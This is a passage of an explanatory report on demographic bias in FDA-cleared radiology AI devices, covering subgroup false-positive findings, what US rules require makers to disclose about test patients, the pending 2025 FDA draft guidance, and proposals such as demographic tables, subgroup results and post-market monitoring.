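Suppose that 30 per cent of older women and 10 per cent of younger women have a 2 per cent risk of cancer within a year, and that everyone else has almost none. A program that scores every woman correctly and flags those at 2 per cent will flag about 30 per cent of the older women who stay healthy and 10 per cent of the younger ones. This may partly explain the high odds ratio for the risk score among women aged 61 to 70 in the Duke study, because breast cancer becomes more common with age.

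The same argument does not easily explain the false positives among Black women. Louis and colleagues note that Black women have a lower reported incidence of breast cancer than White women, so incidence alone should not lead a well-calibrated score to flag them more often.

Kelly and colleagues checked calibration and found that Google's program gave somewhat higher scores than it should have to Asian women and women aged 50 to 59, mostly at thresholds outside the range the screening services used. In the Duke study, Asian women had fewer false positives than White women. The two teams tested different programs, and "Asian" describes different populations in Britain and the United States, so the results do not contradict each other.

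The most useful measure depends on what the device does. If a triage program only moves urgent scans up the queue, a patient it misses waits as long as before, so lower sensitivity in one group means that group benefits less. If a program replaces a human reader, a missed cancer may go untreated. False alarms matter most in screening, where nearly everyone is healthy and each unnecessary recall brings anxiety and more tests.

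Researchers have not agreed on a standard for judging bias in radiology AI. *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Evaluation of AI Algorithmic Biases in Radiology* (2025), a commentary in the journal *Radiology* by a team led by Paul Yi of St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, lists inconsistent statistical definitions of bias among the main obstacles to measuring it. According to Carey, Yi also told reporters that the field has no agreed clinical criteria for when a bias counts as "significant". Statistical significance cannot serve as the criterion, because a trivial gap can be significant in half a million scans and a dangerous one can go undetected in a sample of 21 cancers.

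Yi's team also warns that race and gender are categories that people choose for themselves, and that the categories change over time. It recommends that image collections record age, sex, race and ethnicity along with the hospital, the scanner model, the angle of the image and whether the patient was an inpatient. Researchers could then check whether an apparent racial gap comes from the scanner or the hospital.

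## What do US rules require makers to report, and what changes are proposed?

No FDA regulation requires the maker of a 510(k) device to publish the age, sex, race or ethnicity of its test patients. The agency has asked for this information since 2014, but only in guidance, which makers need not follow if they meet the law another way. The most detailed request is in a January 2025 draft, which the FDA had not finalised as of October 2026.

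### What the law requires

Section 807.92 of Title 21 of the federal regulations, which is binding, sets out what a 510(k) summary must contain (eCFR, the government's online copy, *Content and format of a 510(k) summary*, current to 10 August 2026). If the clearance rests partly on performance data, the summary must briefly discuss the clinical tests and, "where applicable", describe the people on whom the maker tested the device. The discussion must also refer specifically to adverse effects and complications.

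The section does not specify what a description of the test subjects should contain. A maker that wrote "300 adults at four hospitals" could reasonably claim to comply. The FDA issued the section in 1992 and last amended it in December 1994, nine months before it authorised the oldest device on its AI list.

Only the paragraph on clinical tests mentions subjects. The section does not specify whether that paragraph or the one on nonclinical tests covers a program tested on archived scans. A maker that treats such a test as nonclinical could argue that it has no subjects to describe. The FDA accepts amendments to a summary only until it decides on the device, so the section gives a maker no way to add subgroup results gathered later.

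The last line of the section lets the FDA require "any other information reasonably deemed necessary". The agency might be able to use this to ask for a demographic table without rewriting the regulation, although makers could object that asking every applicant for one amounts to a new rule.

Some device types must also meet special controls, which are binding. Section 892.2070 covers "medical image analyzers", programs that mark possible abnormalities on scans. It requires a test set with enough cases from "important cohorts" to estimate performance, with a confidence interval, for each one. Its examples are groups defined by confounding factors, other diseases or how the image was taken, not by sex, age or race. This is the closest binding law comes to requiring subgroup results, but it lets makers and reviewers decide which groups are important.

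### Guidance from 2014 to 2021

FDA guidance from 2014 recommends that makers enrol enough women and men in device studies, analyse the results by sex and report what they find. Guidance from 2017 makes similar recommendations for age, race and ethnicity. Separate advice on collecting race and ethnicity data recommends standard categories, including Black or African American, Asian, and American Indian or Alaska Native. Annalise-AI's categories, "White", "Other" and "Unavailable", merge most of these.

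Both documents are about clinical studies, so their advice on enrolment is of little use to a maker that tests its software on existing images. In October 2021 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices. They state that training and test data should represent the intended patients in characteristics such as age, sex, race and ethnicity, and that users should be told how the device performs in appropriate subgroups. The principles are general, fill one page and set no numerical targets.

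### What the 2025 draft asks for

The FDA released draft guidance on AI-enabled device software on 7 January 2025. One stated aim is to collect evidence on whether a device benefits all relevant demographic groups similarly. The draft covers all three main routes to market. In the draft, as in other FDA guidance, the word "should" means that the agency recommends something but does not require it.

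For the confidential submission, the draft asks makers to describe both the training and the test data, including patients' sex, age, race, ethnicity, height, weight and disease severity, and the scanners and hospitals the data came from. Makers should then analyse performance by these characteristics. If a characteristic is unavailable, they should explain why and justify using the data without it. The FDA accepts that some sources of images will lack such records.

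The draft also explains that the agency wants subgroup results because good performance in some groups can hide worse performance in others, and poor performance "could make the device unsafe for use in those groups". The agency adds that such a result could affect the range of patients for whom the device is intended. This gives makers a disincentive to report poor subgroup results.

Under the draft, makers should generally take test data from different sites than the training data, and should not rely on a single site. The draft suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. The median was already four among makers that reported their number of sites, according to the audit by Lin and colleagues. The draft's sections on data and labelling set no minimum number of patients for any group, so a maker could follow them and still test its device on only three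 Black patients with the disease.

Under the draft, makers should explain in the labelling how a device performs "across important subgroups", such as those defined by sex, age, race and ethnicity, with a confidence interval for every estimate. If hospitals can choose between alert thresholds, they should get subgroup results for each one. The labelling list includes the demographic distribution of the data used to develop the device, but not that of the test data.

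The public summary should describe the data sets used to develop and validate the device, "including demographic characteristics", according to MedTech Dive. If makers did this, auditors would find demographic information in nearly every new summary of a device tested on patients.

Under the draft, the FDA would also ask makers for some of the information that Youssef and colleagues found missing from radiology summaries. This includes the instructions given to the people who label images, the qualifications of the clinicians who set the correct answers and a measure of how often they disagree. But makers would provide it in their submissions, which the public does not see.

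### Where the draft stands

The FDA has repeatedly missed its own deadlines for this guidance. Its device centre sorts planned guidance into an A-list of priorities and a B-list that it will publish as resources permit, according to the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)*. The FDA put the draft on its A-list for fiscal 2024, missed the deadline and moved it to the next year's list, according to *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a note by the law firm King & Spalding.

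| Fiscal year (to 30 September) | The device centre's plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Publish the draft (A-list) | Missed |
| 2025 | Publish the draft (A-list) | Published on 7 January 2025 |
| 2026 | Publish the final version (B-list) | Missed |
| 2027 | Publish the final version (top priority) | Due by 30 September 2027 |

The B-list entry comes from the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, which listed two other final documents in the same category. The device centre had completed one of them, on human factors, by July 2026, according to the FDA's news log. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on 2 October that finishing the AI guidance had become one of the agency's top priorities for the next 12 months. The January 2025 text therefore appears to be the latest version as of December 2026.

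The final wording on demographics is uncertain. The agency published the draft 13 days before the change of administration, and has since cut diversity-related wording from both its guidance on sex-specific data and its list of AI devices. It could cut such wording here too and keep the technical substance, including the request for performance by subgroup. It could also cut the list of characteristics. An archived copy of the FDA page from March 2026 still shows the January 2025 draft, marked "Not for implementation".

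Public reaction does not explain the delay. The FDA had received 48 comments when the comment period closed in April 2025, according to *FDA Product Centers Collaborate on AI Draft Guidance*, a blog post by the insurer Medmarc. Some commenters objected that the draft applies to every kind of AI, not only advanced types.

The draft could influence makers before it is final, since they can expect reviewers to ask about the same points, but nobody has measured whether it has. Reporting was already rising after 2021, so an increase in 2025 would not by itself show that the draft caused it.

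### Generative AI devices

Generative AI produces new text or images, as a chatbot does. By June 2026 the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device that uses it, according to the Congressional Research Service. On 18 August the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might regulate such devices and asked for comments by 19 October. Guidance on the subject is also a priority for fiscal 2027.

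In its framework for generative AI medical devices, the FDA suggests rating a device's risk by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The FDA compares its approach to testing with the way doctors train and qualify. A device would first take benchmark tests without patients, then go through a clinical stage to confirm that it works as intended.

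The agency's announcement does not mention demographic reporting. Such reporting will be harder for these devices than for a program that reads X-rays, because a benchmark made of written questions has no patients to count. A chatbot's answers could also vary with a patient's language or way of describing symptoms, which tables of age, sex and race do not record.

The paper received more than 500 comments, over ten times as many as the 2025 draft, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

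### Diversity plans for clinical studies

One federal law, the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of 2022, deals directly with who takes part in device studies. As the FDA notes in the 2025 draft, the act requires sponsors to send the agency a "diversity action plan" for studies of certain devices. The plan sets enrolment goals by age group, sex, race and ethnicity, and explains the reasons for them and how the sponsor intends to meet them.

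The duty applies only to studies that begin enrolling at least 180 days after the FDA publishes final guidance on the plans. The agency issued draft guidance in June 2024 and took it down in January 2025 along with other pages on diversity. It restored the draft in February, after a federal court ordered health agencies to put back pages they had removed. The FDA missed the June 2025 deadline for the final version, so sponsors still have no date from which they must comply. It did not include the final guidance in the device centre's plans for fiscal 2026.

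The law would do little for most AI devices even if it were working. Most makers that describe their data collection used existing records and so enrolled nobody. The plans also go to the FDA and not to the public, and they set goals for enrolment rather than report results.

### Rules for hospitals and health-record software

Two other federal rules from 2024 deal with bias in clinical software, but neither applies to device makers as such. The first implements section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Since May 2025 it has required hospitals, clinics and insurers to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their decision-support tools use race, sex, age or similar traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

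A program that reads an X-ray usually takes only the image as its input, so the duty to identify tools that use demographic inputs may not apply to it. Yet AI can detect a patient's demographic group from the image alone. The general ban on discrimination still applies to the hospital, which would need subgroup results to know whether it had a discrimination problem.

The second rule covers companies that want federal certification for their electronic health-record software. If they supply a predictive tool with it, they must let users see standard information about the tool, including how well the training data represented different groups and the results of fairness tests. This is the closest federal law comes to requiring a label for medical AI, but it covers only tools that the health-record company itself supplies. It therefore doesn't cover the many FDA-authorised imaging programs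 that come from other companies and run on a scanner or in an image archive.

In December 2025 the office that runs the certification programme proposed deleting these disclosures as part of a wider cut in its requirements. The 2024 rule remains in effect unless a final rule replaces it.

### Proposals that would reduce public information

Some recent changes and proposals would leave fewer devices with a public summary to audit, because tools that never go through FDA review don't have one. On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on decision-support software. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency now says it will not enforce device rules against some tools that give a doctor a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions for exclusion.

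A larger change would have affected radiology. In October 2025 a manufacturer asked the FDA to exempt four types of radiology software from 510(k) review under certain conditions, including triage programs and programs that detect or diagnose suspected cancer, according to the agency's notice in the Federal Register. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices of all types through 510(k) in 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

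AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* reported that the petition argued the United States had an "innovation gap" in radiology AI. According to the American College of Radiology (ACR), in return for the exemption, makers would monitor their products after sale, give users more information and accept limits on which sites could have the software. The college urged the FDA to protect patient safety and device effectiveness.

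On 1 April 2026, the FDA refused a request to exempt radiology AI devices from review. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, it cited variable device performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale. It also rejected the argument that earlier clearances of similar devices make review unnecessary. Under 16 September, the FDA's log lists another Federal Register notice on exempting these devices. It is unclear from the one-line entry whether the notice records the refusal or reopens the question.

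### A required table or a standard label

The simplest remedy is to require every summary to include a table of how many test patients belonged to each sex, age, racial and ethnic group, with a column for unknown. The FDA could do this by amending section 807.92. It would also have to cover makers that file a 510(k) statement instead of a summary, because they could otherwise leave out the table.

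Some makers would have to leave much of the table blank because the archives that supplied their images did not record race. This is a weak objection to the table, since buyers would still learn something from seeing race listed as 100 per cent unknown. A stronger objection is that the table would not show whether the device works equally well for each group.

The FDA could also require subgroup reporting one device type at a time, by writing it into the special controls for each new type. It regularly creates new types, including quantitative imaging software in June 2026 and heart-related notification software in September, according to its log. It could ask for body size or skin tone where those matter more than race. The agency is already working on guidance for pulse oximeters, fingertip sensors that can overstate blood oxygen in people with darker skin. Working type by type would be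 slow, and the types that cover most current devices would not change unless the FDA amended them too.

The FDA's 2025 draft guidance suggests, but does not require, adding a model card to a device's labelling. This standard label would put the same facts in the same place for every product, so products would be easier to compare and auditors would no longer have to guess what a maker meant. Its value depends on whether makers must fill in every line. Labelling reaches users more reliably than it reaches researchers or patients.

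### Publishing results for each group

Subgroup results would show whether a device works equally well for different demographic groups, which a demographic table does not. The objection to reporting them is that a typical test includes too few diseased patients from small groups to give reliable figures. Readers might mistake one missed case for bias, or a perfect score for proof that the device works equally well for everyone.

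Publishing confidence intervals and raw counts alongside the results would reduce that risk.

Makers also have a commercial reason not to report results by demographic group. A company that reports a sensitivity of 90 per cent overall and 80 per cent in older women looks worse than a rival that reports only the 90 per cent, even if the rival's device has the same weakness. Requiring every maker to report these results would remove that disadvantage for new devices. It would help with the 1,614 entries already on the list only if it also applied to them, and few makers would welcome having to go back to old test data.

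### Monitoring after sale

Hospitals use a device on far more patients than its maker tests, so monitoring after sale could produce evidence on groups too small to study beforehand. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the real-world performance of AI devices. Congress ordered the agency to report on whether it needs new legal powers to oversee performance after sale, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the FDA identify the changes to the law it would need.

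Existing adverse event reports cannot show how error rates differ between patient groups. Each report covers one incident, and nobody can calculate a group's error rate without knowing how many of its patients had the test. A missed tumour may also come to light years later, when no one connects it with the software.

Proper monitoring requires hospitals to record which patients had the disease, what result the device gave and which group each patient belonged to. Mansuri and colleagues did this for a clot detector on 30,678 scans, and their interval for Hispanic patients was still 13 points wide. Smaller hospitals would have to pool their data to learn anything about such groups. Hospitals would probably bear much of the cost unless the rules or their contracts required the makers to pay.

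Updates add to the case for monitoring because an update that improves a program overall could make it worse for one group. Since 2022 the law has let makers carry out planned changes without a new submission if they described them in advance, according to the Congressional Research Service, so no new summary would record the change. The Congressional Research Service also reports the opposing view that the FDA's current powers are adequate and flexible enough. The FDA's refusal of the radiology petition suggests that it does not yet trust monitoring to replace review before sale.

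### What buyers could demand

Without waiting for the FDA, hospitals could refuse to buy a product unless its maker supplies the demographics of its test patients and its results for each group. The federal ban on discrimination gives hospitals a reason to ask. Large hospital systems and purchasing groups have the most influence, while a small hospital may have to accept what the maker offers. Buyers' requests would work best if they included publication, because information given to one buyer under a confidentiality agreement does not help the next.

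### The makers' case

Industry's general argument is that poorly designed rules keep useful products from patients. In an October 2026 letter, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned the FDA that a framework "poorly calibrated, in either direction" could delay access, discourage investment and cause the United States to lose its lead in medical AI. It also argued that generative AI can widen access to care in underserved communities. If that is right, delay would harm some of the patients demographic reporting is meant to protect. The letter is about generative AI, but makers of other devices could make the same argument.

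The cost of reporting depends on what regulators ask for. Publishing figures that a maker already has should cost little. Finding enough new patients from a small group can cost a great deal, although searching archives for confirmed cases is cheaper. FDA Law Blog's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* (2025) advised makers to expect to spend more time on design documents under the FDA's draft guidance, which includes an appendix with a table of what to submit. This extra work is hardest on small companies.

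A maker may not want competitors to know which hospitals supplied its images or how it labelled them, both of which are requested in the draft as part of the submission. Confidentiality is a weaker argument against publishing a table of patients by age, sex and race, which reveals neither. A table that combined several traits at one named hospital could compromise the privacy of patients in very small groups, but a maker can avoid this by reporting totals across all its sites.
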